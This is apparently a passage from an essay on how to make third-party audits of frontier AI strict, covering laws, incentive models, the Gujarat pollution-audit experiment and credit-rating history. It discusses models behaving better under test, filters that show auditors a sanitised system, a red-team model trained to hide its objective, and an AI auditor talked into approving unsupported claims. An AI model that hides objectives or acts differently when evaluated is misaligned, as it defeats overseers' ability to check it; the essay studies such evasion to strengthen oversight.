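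The order also asked the state to consult national experts and send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026. They were to consider placing recognised auditors inside frontier developers, having those auditors verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and widening the reporting of incidents in which a company loses control of a model. They were also to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government could verify. Only the kill switch directly concerns stopping a system, and the recommendations would not be binding on their own.

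#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to attaching serious consequences to a bad finding. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if it wants to investigate a systemic risk or lacks the information to judge whether the company complies. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code.

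The Commission can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access or supplies misleading information. Because negligence is covered, a company could be liable if its model behaves better under test without the company intending it, provided the company ought to have noticed the gap.

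If the system is again worth a tenth of the company's revenue, a fine of 3% of turnover is 30 on the illustration's scale, which is much larger than the Illinois fine but well below the starting value of 200. Even if b were 1 and punishment certain, disguise would yield 69, more than the 65 from fixing the system. If the Commission's experts could raise d from 0.2 to 0.25, disguise would yield only 62.5 and the developer would fix the system. So the Commission's power to demand access may matter more than the size of its fines.

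The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and it is too early to know how readily it will use them. A private auditor's bad report would not trigger them automatically, because the Commission would have to learn of the problem and decide to act.

#### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's four commitments. The signatories will run internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and give oversight to an independent board committee. The committee receives the auditor's reports and is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems.

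President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. A signatory's board can still block a release, so b need not be 0, but b depends on directors whose company gains from deployment.

The Accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from formal qualifications for auditors, but the omissions are clear from the commitments themselves. Because of them, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different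 rigour.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would embed outside evaluators in frontier developers. OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Embedding could raise d considerably, because an evaluator who works alongside staff is harder to deceive than one who sees only what the company sends. Bogen, who worked on responsible AI at Meta before joining the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In the illustration, she is right when b is 0, because the developer would submit the unsafe system openly and deploy it even if the evaluator could detect every disguise.

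## What makes an auditor choose to be strict

The illustration treats the detection rates u and d as fixed, but an auditor partly chooses them. It can hire specialists, build new tests and spend months on a system, or it can run a standard set of questions and write up the answers. Either way, the client gets a pass-or-fail report. A regulator or customer who can't repeat the work will struggle to tell a good audit from a poor one, and if both earn the same fee, the poor one is more profitable.

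An auditor can be lenient by setting a low pass mark or by not looking hard enough for problems. The models below are mostly about the second.

### A market with good and poor auditors

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government might pay private auditors when it can't tell which ones are good. The journal version (Bova, 2024) uses the same model and tests more of its assumptions.

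Every AI company in the model must have an auditor. In the main example, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a poor one never does. An auditor breaks even by auditing poorly and loses 1 by auditing well. The auditor chooses which kind to be, and the company sees that choice before deciding how to behave. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only under a good auditor. Skipping safety work makes a company faster, so it usually reaches the market first and takes the prize, unless it causes a disaster or the auditor catches it. In the main example, a company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

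The model has 50 auditors and 50 companies, none of which calculates the best strategy. From time to time, one of them looks at a random peer and may copy it, with a higher probability the more the peer earns. Very rarely, one tries something new at random. The result is the share of time the market spends in each combination of auditor and company behaviour in the long run. These rules seem a fair description of an industry that is still learning what pays, though large developers may plan further ahead, as the paper acknowledges.

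### Paying for catches

A subsidy has to depend on something the government can observe, because a flat one wouldn't reduce the profit advantage of poor auditing over strict auditing. The government could pay auditors only when they catch an unsafe company, or it could pay every auditor and take the money back from those that turn out to have missed one. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme "Vigilant Incentives".

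Suppose that the payment is 2 and good auditing still costs 1. The paper's formulas then give these payoffs:

| How companies behave | Pay per catch: good auditor | Pay per catch: poor auditor | Pay unless missed: good auditor | Pay unless missed: poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |

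The first row matters most because it covers the companies that a good auditor can influence. Under pay-per-catch, the good auditor scares these companies into behaving safely, so it finds nothing and loses the 1 it spent on the audit. The poor auditor also finds nothing but loses nothing, because it spent nothing on the audit. Auditors therefore learn to do poor audits, and the companies go back to being unsafe. If the government instead pays unless a failure is missed, the good auditor is paid 2 and ends up with 1 after spending on the audit, while the poor auditor lets an unsafe company through and loses the payment.

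In the last row, the good auditor's expected payment under the second scheme is 2 × 0.6², or 0.72, which doesn't cover its costs. The detection rate is squared, apparently because companies compete in pairs and the auditor keeps the money only if it catches both. These payoffs imply that a payment of about 2.8 is needed to encourage good auditing when companies are always unsafe, although Bova states that 2 is enough. The discrepancy doesn't affect the first row.

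The payment needed to sustain good auditing against companies that respond to it depends on how often a poor auditor catches unsafe companies. If a poor auditor never catches any, a payment above 1 is enough. If a poor auditor catches some unsafe companies with probability p, the payment must exceed 1/(1 − p²), which is about 1.33 when p is one half. The government would then pay more for a smaller improvement.

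With a payment of 1.2, pay-per-catch produced no good auditors in the long run, and companies behaved as if nobody were auditing them. The second scheme produced many good auditors, but the market was unstable. Companies sometimes drifted into always being safe, auditors then stopped investing because they no longer needed to, and unsafe behaviour returned.

Combining the schemes can also go wrong. Bova found that good auditing collapsed when 20% of the money went on catches, but could survive at 10%. This seems to be because the payment was small. Taking 20% from a payment of 1.2 leaves 0.96 for the second scheme, just below the cost of good auditing, while taking 10% leaves 1.08, which covers it. With a payment of 2, spending 20% on catches would probably do little damage.

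An auditor paid for finding faults may also invent or exaggerate some when real ones are scarce. This needn't count against the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who report security flaws. The company offers the money, wants to know about the flaw and usually suffers no penalty when somebody finds it, so it has little reason to hide anything. If a regulator began to punish companies for the flaws that bounty hunters found, companies would have more reason to hide them.

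### Deterrence and over-regulation

Good auditors change companies' behaviour only if they catch enough of the unsafe ones. In the main example, an unsafe company develops 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The paper doesn't report the lowest detection rate that would deter such a company. A rough calculation from the paper's payoffs gives about 40%, after restoring a speed factor that one entry in the table seems to omit. As in the illustration, the threshold depends on what the company gains by being unsafe, so 40% isn't a target for real auditors.

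The 60% detection rate best balances deterrence against over-regulation, the paper's term for slowing down companies that society would prefer to let take risks. At the speed advantage of 1.5, society in the model prefers safety whenever the risk of disaster is above 33%, but unaudited companies choose it only when the risk is above about 78%. Auditors who catch about 60% of unsafe companies lower that threshold to roughly 33%. If they catch more, they also deter companies from risks that, in the model, are worth taking.

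Those risks can be very high. In an example about large language models, Bova and colleagues assume a disaster risk of around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage, and conclude that auditing would mainly cause over-regulation. They reach this conclusion because "society" in the basic model consists only of AI companies, and a disaster harms only the company responsible. When they add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of getting AI early, auditing does much better, and over-regulation is no longer an important concern if the harm is large enough. This version of the model is the relevant one for an audit meant to prevent mass casualties.

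The paper also compares private auditors with a government inspector who always works at the 60% rate. In the model, the inspector deters every company that should be deterred, but also slows many that should not be. Private auditors cause less over-regulation because they lose too many payments when companies remain unsafe despite good auditing, and so they give up. Bova and colleagues regard this as a useful failsafe. But auditors would also give up if companies remained unsafe because they were good at disguise, and in that case the public would want auditors to try harder.

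The small size of the market is a further reason for caution. In the journal version, cutting the number of AI companies from 50 to 10 made their behaviour noisier and weakened the benefits of auditing. By most counts, fewer than ten developers are at the frontier. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, but auditors in the model don't compete for clients.

### Somebody has to find the missed failures

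The second scheme works in theory because it assumes the government always discovers a missed failure. Suppose instead that the government discovers one with probability m. When companies are safe only under a good auditor, the good auditor earns the payment minus 1, while the poor auditor keeps the full payment unless the government discovers its mistake. Good auditing therefore pays only if the payment is more than 1/m. A payment of 2 is enough if the government discovers more than half of missed failures, but if it discovers only one in ten, the payment has to exceed 10.

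Disguise makes this harder in two ways. It lowers m, because a disguise that fooled the auditor may fool everyone else. It also means that a good auditor no longer guarantees a safe company. Suppose a developer disguises its system whoever the auditor is, and a good auditor catches a share d of such systems while a poor one catches none. Good auditors now miss failures too and sometimes lose the payment, so the payment has to exceed 1/(d × m). The table uses the illustration's starting value of 20% for d.

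| Chance that a missed failure comes to light (m) | Payment needed if companies are safe under a good auditor | Payment needed if companies always use disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 50 |

Pay-per-catch looks better against companies that always disguise unsafe output. The payment then only has to exceed 1/d, or 5, no matter how few missed failures come to light, because the auditor reports its own catches. So the case against pay-per-catch depends on auditors being able to deter companies from disguising unsafe output. If they can't, paying for catches at least gives auditors a reason to look for it, provided somebody checks that the catches are real.

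Is m likely to be high for frontier AI? Volkswagen's defeat device went undetected for years, although anyone could buy the car and test it. A filter that a developer applies only to the auditor's account would leave no trace in the product. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which a red team trained a language model to pursue an objective without revealing it. Several teams of auditors found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. A government checking whether an auditor had missed something could therefore need more access than the auditor had.

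Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that monitors AI companies independently. Waiting for accidents would be a poor substitute, because an unsafe system may do no visible harm for years, and if audits work well there will be few accidents to judge anyone by. Auditors might then compete on finding small faults, but this shows skill only if the same methods also find dangerous ones. A back-check, which repeats part of an audit, can reveal a missed fault before anyone is hurt.

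### Reputation and Arthur Andersen

An auditor with a good reputation has something to lose even if no government pays it. Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, is the standard example of how much an auditor can lose. It audited Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron, and the firm gave up auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

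Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion. If a threat to reputation were enough to keep an auditor strict, it should have been enough here. One explanation for why it wasn't is that the partners who handled Enron depended on that client much more than the firm did. Another is that the threat was remote until Enron ran out of money. It's also hard to say how much of the damage to Andersen came from its lost reputation, because the criminal case would have threatened its business whatever its clients thought of it.

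Losing future business adds to what the auditor forfeits when a miss comes to light. With a payment of 2, a quality cost of 1 and m at 10%, good auditing pays if a discovered miss also costs the auditor more than 8 in lost business, assuming that companies behave safely under a good auditor. An auditor with many clients could easily have that much to lose, but one with two or three may not. A reputation for strictness could even cost the smaller auditor work if the developers it examines choose their own auditor.

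How auditors earn their reputation also matters. Bova warns that a rating system that gave auditors credit for exposing unsafe companies would work like pay-per-catch, especially if ratings brought in future contracts. Under such a system, an auditor whose clients had all become safe would appear to be doing nothing.

### Users who look at the auditor's record

Users can also put pressure on auditors by refusing to rely on those with bad records. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three groups: users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. The regulators, which can be private audit firms, earn money whenever a user adopts a system, and enforcement costs them extra.

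If users can't tell strict regulators from lax ones, enforcement adds to a regulator's costs without adding to its income, so regulators never enforce. Heavier fines for developers make no difference because nobody imposes them. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators stop enforcing because there is nobody left to catch, and developers become unsafe until catching them pays again.

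The cycle can end if users adopt a system only when its regulator has a good record. In the paper's low-cost case, a regulator earns 4 from each adoption and enforcement costs 0.5. Even when every developer is safe, a regulator that stops enforcing saves 0.5 but loses 4 from every user who cares about its record. Enforcing is therefore worthwhile if more than one user in eight would otherwise stay away. The threshold is higher for developers, because being safe costs them 0.5 and a fine costs them 1.5. For safety to be worthwhile, at least a third of their dealings must involve both an adopting user and an enforcing regulator.

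In the expensive case, enforcement costs 5 and the most a regulator can lose is 4, so it has no incentive to enforce even if every user cares. Alalawi and colleagues find that users' caution can then harm them where AI carries little risk, because they go without a system that would have benefited them. They consider high costs plausible for frontier AI because a regulator needs expensive hardware and has to compete with developers for staff, and they suggest that governments subsidise the more promising evaluators.

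The model assumes that users can see regulators' records before deciding and that those records are accurate. If unsafe output can be disguised, a poor auditor that has passed ten unsafe systems may have the same clean record as a good one that has passed ten safe systems. It would help a little if, as the paper suggests, evaluators registered their planned experiments before testing an AI model and later explained how they dealt with surprises. Readers could then judge how hard an auditor had looked without waiting for it to miss something.

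### Liability

A government could fine auditors for bad work or let injured people sue them. Bova finds that a large enough penalty for negligence drives out poor auditors except where the risks are lowest. Such penalties could be much smaller than those needed to deter a developer, because an auditor doesn't win the prize for being first to market. The paper also warns, though it doesn't model this, that there might be no auditors at all if good ones were also likely to face large fines.

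In the earlier example, companies always use disguise, a good auditor catches 20% of cases, and one missed failure in ten comes to light. If auditors have to pay for every discovered miss, good auditing is more profitable than poor auditing only when that payment exceeds 50. But with a payment that large and a fee of 2, both kinds of auditor expect to lose about 3 per audit, so neither would take the job unless the fee rose by at least 3.

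Negligence rules avoid much of this because a careful auditor doesn't pay damages for what it misses. The good auditor then always earns 1, and a poor auditor earns less than that once a discovered miss costs it more than 10, a fifth of the earlier figure. Courts would have to tell careful work from careless work afterwards, but they could demand the auditor's working papers, which customers don't see. They would also need some agreement about what a careful audit of a frontier model involves. As with developers, an auditor can't pay more in damages than it has.

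### Deposits

An auditor could instead put up the money in advance. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for "skills", packages of instructions and software that an AI agent can load. At least five auditors examine each skill and vote on whether it is safe, and auditors with better records get more weight. The system approves the skill if "safe" gets at least 60% of the weighted vote. Each auditor puts down a deposit. Those who vote with the final decision earn a reward, and those who vote against it lose twice the full reward.

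New auditors earn at most a tenth of the full reward but risk the same loss, so voting makes financial sense for them only if they are about 95% sure of being on the winning side. An auditor with the best possible record needs to be only 67% sure. The rule is meant to stop anyone from swinging a vote by creating many false identities, but it also gives new auditors a strong reason to vote as they expect others to.

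In a simulation of 600 rounds with 15 honest auditors and five malicious ones, the balances of auditors who always voted honestly grew from 100 to 189. The balances of malicious auditors who voted correctly only 30% of the time fell to zero. Shen and colleagues also prove that honest voting is the best strategy in a single round, but the proof assumes that all other auditors vote truthfully and that their verdict is correct.

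Disguise undermines that assumption because it can fool most of the auditors at once. Suppose five auditors with perfect records examine a disguised skill, and only one has the tools to see through the disguise. The other four vote "safe", the skill passes, and the auditor who was right loses 2. The design allows a second audit to overturn the approval, in which case the four lose 2 each and the dissenter receives 40% of their combined loss, or 3.2. Leaving aside any effect on its record, the auditor who saw the problem would make more money by voting "unsafe" only if the chance of a correction is above about 58%.

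That threshold comes from punishing disagreement before anyone knows who was right. If the system fined auditors only after a second audit, the dissenter would not be fined for disagreeing, but it would still give up the reward of 1 for agreeing. It would vote "unsafe" if the chance of a correction were above about 19%. A frontier developer's audit may have only one auditor and no other vote to disagree with, so a deposit would have to be held until somebody has checked the audit.

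## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays its fee and decides whether to hire it again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Under this arrangement, even a skilled auditor can go easy on a client without being bribed.

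### How a client gets a lenient auditor

Suppose three auditors are equally honest but weigh doubtful evidence differently. Developers that know their records will hire the one most likely to pass their systems. None of the three has changed a finding, but the most lenient now gets most of the work, and the other two have a reason to become more lenient.

The hope of being rehired adds to the pressure to pass a client. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 1 on each yearly audit and has a 90% chance each year of being rehired. It can expect a further profit of 9 from that client. If a failing report halves the chance of being rehired next year, the report costs the auditor an expected 4.5, more than four times its profit on the audit. If the auditor also makes a profit of 5 a year advising the client, and would lose that work along with the audits, the same report costs it 27. Partly for this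 reason, US law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

Competition on price can also make audits less strict. A client that cares more about getting a certificate than about what the audit finds has little reason to pay for careful work, so an auditor can win the contract by skipping tests and charging less.

Opinion shopping works even better if the client can see a result before deciding whether to use it. In the illustration, a strict auditor fails 20% of disguised systems. Suppose a developer whose system fails can hire a second auditor, keep the first result secret and avoid any penalty. If the two auditors' mistakes are independent, a disguised system passes at least one audit 96% of the time. Ignoring audit fees, the payoff from disguise rises from 71 to 91, while fixing the system yields about 70. Each auditor would have to detect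 about 50% of disguised systems, instead of 25%, before fixing became the better choice. The second audit helps the developer unless a disguise that one auditor detects never fools the other.

Competition also has benefits, because more auditors can examine more systems, and rivals can specialise or invent better tests. Its effect on quality depends on who awards the contracts. Auditors gain by being agreeable if the developer chooses them, but a client who wants accurate results and can recognise them gives auditors a reason to be accurate.

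### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested such a change in Gujarat, the Indian state where they also ran the experiment that doubled inspections. In 1996, the state's High Court had ordered yearly environmental audits of highly polluting plants because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing the limits. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its water and air pollution.

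The rules let the regulator strike off an auditor for a false report and barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors apparently did not take all the readings they reported.

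The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly put 233 plants under a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
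- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a typical audit and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds, and the colleges could not compete with them for these plants.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

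Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some plants under the old system. The researchers did not warn those plants' auditors or use the results to set anyone's pay, so the two groups could be compared.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limits, while back-checks found that about 56% were. The difference, 28.8 percentage points, is the rate of false compliance. Under the reform, this rate was 23.4 points lower, at about 5.4 points. The auditors' readings for particulates, an air pollutant, were suspiciously tidy.

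| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| False compliance, all pollutants | 28.8 points | About 5.4 points |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who invents a figure in that range makes the plant look legal without making it stand out. The reform made this less common but did not end it.

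The same audit firms reported differently depending on who hired them and who checked their work, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings from reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than readings from plants under the other system.

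### Cleaner plants, mostly at the dirty end

The researchers measured pollution themselves about six months after the last audits. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, which enlarged the estimate. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues prefer the larger figure because those plants had long records of violations, which suggests the readings were real.

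The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution but moderate offenders did not, which matches how the regulator punished them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% where it was more than ten times the limit. This pattern and the experiment with extra inspections both suggest that honest auditing changed behaviour only where a bad report had serious consequences.

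The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They describe the figures as far from definitive, partly because they counted only some of the cost of reducing pollution.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show the effect of each part of the reform, because every plant in the reformed group received the whole package. Testing the parts separately would have required many more plants.

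Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. Auditors who were paid more but not back-checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. With back-checks alone, plants would still choose whom to hire, so auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid too little, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

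There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus improved accuracy, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

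A regulator that copied only one part, such as the central fund, would therefore have little reason to expect the same result.

### From 473 factories to a few AI developers

The main lesson probably carries over, because it concerns what auditors do when a client controls their income, though the size of the effect may differ.

Gujarat's auditors mostly knew how to find the truth but had little reason to report it. Pollution is also easy to check, since the colleges could repeat the auditors' measurements at the same points with the same equipment. If a developer's disguise fools an auditor, it will probably fool a back-checker using the same tests too. Plants under both systems also knew when the auditor was coming and could have cut their pollution for the day. The experiment therefore provides evidence about making auditors report what they find, but little about d, their ability to see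 through disguise.

The scheme would be harder to run with few audits. If each audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor with 15 clients has about a 4% chance of escaping checks all year, but one with two clients has a 64% chance. A bonus based on one or two checks would also depend heavily on luck. But with so few frontier developers, a regulator could afford to check every audit, if it could find someone qualified.

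Random assignment is less useful when there are only three or four possible auditors, and even less so when each specialises in a different risk. A new auditor would also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

The regulator in Gujarat also had the power to penalize plants, and had cut off utilities at about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. Few of the AI rules in force give anyone comparable power after a bad audit. Finally, the experiment's two years may have been too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

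### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to judge how risky the securities were. According to Scholl in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, if an employee of one agency thought a security did not deserve AAA, the safest rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. Lee and Schantl (2017) explain that a company can shop for ratings like this because it sees each rating privately before deciding whether to buy it.

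*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models the market for credit ratings. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take ratings at face value, when losing their reputation would hurt them less, and during booms. Two competing agencies also serve investors worse than a single agency with the same rating policy would, because issuers can shop around for a better rating.

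One proposed remedy for conflicts of interest in credit ratings is to make the issuer pay before the agency proposes a rating, and to make every rating public. Paying first stops the agency's fee from depending on whether the issuer likes the result, and publication stops the issuer from hiding ratings it didn't like. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required payment upfront. For AI, the equivalent of publishing every rating would be a public register of the audits a developer commissions that lists each audit before the work starts.

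Ratings shopping can inflate results even if every agency is honest. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, from *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, agencies give simple assets similar ratings, so issuers gain little by shopping. Once assets are complex enough for honest agencies to disagree, issuers gain by publishing only the best rating. Suppose three auditors score a system without bias, and their errors are normally distributed. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the three scores will be too high by about 0.8 points on average. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the best score will be too high by about 8.5.

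Frontier AI audits resemble the complex case. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessors differ in their assumptions about threats, scoring rules and test procedures, and often don't state what counts as a pass. A developer could therefore benefit from shopping around even if every auditor were honest. Common standards would reduce that benefit by making honest auditors agree more often.

The data broadly support the models. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of Fitch in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As competition from Fitch increased, the older agencies' ratings rose, matched market prices less closely and became worse at predicting default. Fitch's growth wasn't randomly assigned, so something else may explain part of the decline in quality.

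Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that compare different judgements of the same debt. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that a credit rating agency's internal monitoring team judged certain securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that the difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

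All these studies could compare ratings with defaults or market prices. An AI auditor's verdict can't be checked against comparable data, so the same kind of inflation could go unnoticed for longer.

### Rotation, concentration and fees in accounting

Companies still pay their own financial auditors, even after the industry's worst scandals. After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put a non-profit oversight board in charge of auditors of public companies. The board decides who may audit, investigates firms and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator argued for mandatory rotation, which would have made companies change auditors regularly, but it was not adopted.

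Rotation weakens an auditor's incentive to please a client in order to keep its business. In the earlier example, a failing report cost the auditor 4.5 in future profit, but an auditor in its last permitted year has no future profit from that client to lose. It may also worry that its successor will expose poor work. But a new auditor knows less about the client.

Gujarat's old system already required plants to change auditors after three years, but auditors still falsely reported compliance on a large scale. Plants chose the new auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency. The experiment did not vary the three-year limit, so it can't show whether reporting would have been even worse without it.

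When there are only a few auditors, each has a larger reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues think this can improve audits even when clients do the hiring, though they add that American history shows it isn't enough. But a regulator may also be afraid of losing one of them. Scholl argues that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms for this reason, and notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. If only one organisation could properly test for biological risks, a government would find it just as hard to withdraw its licence.

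Fees can be a problem when they are too low, as in Gujarat, or when one client provides too much of an auditor's income. Capping the share of income from any one client would address the second problem, but such a cap would not have restrained Arthur Andersen, because Enron provided too small a share of its income.

### An auditor that can be talked round

Things other than money can also influence an auditor. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports a 2026 simulation in which AI agents played both auditor and client. It covered 150 borderline cases about purchasing, access to systems and disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each, the client had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the rules.

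The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the test, the client then replied and the auditor gave a final verdict. The main measure was how often the auditor objected at first, received no new evidence and still approved the decision, which happened in 12% of cases. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced this to 4%.

In one case, a model had met its overall target but performed poorly for some small-business customers. When the auditor noticed the gap, the client admitted it and suggested approving the model with a disclosure and a promise of more testing. The final reports in such cases kept the objection as a caveat but approved the decision.

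When the client had no chance to reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. This is limited evidence, because an auditor with a true error rate of 11% would still make no mistakes in 25 cases about one time in 20. The post also has only one author. The AI auditor had no fee or client to lose, so the simulation tests the effect of persuasion, not payment.

Its result still matters for audit design, because companies need a chance to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The post suggests a rule that would keep this right of reply but limit its influence. An auditor that has called a claim unsupported could approve it only after receiving evidence for it or explaining in writing why the claim no longer matters. The author admits the rule may be too rigid, since a good argument can properly change someone's mind without new facts.

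### The AI audit market in late 2026

Few organisations audit AI, and they are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had perhaps a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart had far less. Demand has grown since then. Brundage works for AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, and several of his co-authors work for evaluators, so they have an interest in the field growing.

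These organisations rarely had more than a few weeks for an assessment and had much less computing power than the developers. In December 2025, eight of them, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. All eight are based in the United States or the United Kingdom.

Most of auditors' funding comes from donations and developers' payments. METR refuses developers' money, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on developers for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She did not name them, and the remark doesn't show that any evaluator has softened a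 finding.

Access can therefore work much like a fee. An evaluator that loses a developer's cooperation loses the material for its research and much of its usefulness to donors, and it can't easily find another developer to work with because there are so few at the frontier. In the earlier calculation, the auditor's profit of 1 could also represent a year of access.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluation. They asked developers to give several evaluation groups access at once. This would make it harder for a developer to punish a critical group by dropping it. Developers could still shop for a favourable evaluation unless all the groups were free to publish their findings, which depends on their contracts.

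### The dispute over licensed private auditors

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments license private organisations to regulate AI developers. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, promotes a similar plan. As Scholl describes it, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses "independent verification organisations" to check for them. A developer that opts in chooses which organisation certifies it, and certification partly protects it from lawsuits. An organisation that fails to secure the outcomes can lose its licence.

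Supporters want to separate technical questions from political ones. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that such auditors could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Supporters also expect competition to push auditors to improve the science of measuring safety faster than a government agency might. The two plans differ on enforcement. Hadfield and Clark would let the private regulator impose its own penalties, while under Fathom's plan, according to Scholl, the auditor's only serious sanction would be to drop a paying client.

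Scholl thinks auditors would compete on speed and cost. Once an auditor meets the government's minimum, being stricter loses it customers. Governments had certified the rating agencies too, but the penalties took about a decade and never threatened the agencies' survival. An agency that refused to inflate ratings would have lost business immediately. Scholl adds that the buyer of a building wants a strict fire code because the buyer would suffer in a fire, but a business that buys an AI system may prefer a lightly checked one if the worst harm would fall on other people.

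He argues that assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around, but would also remove the competition that was supposed to produce better tests.

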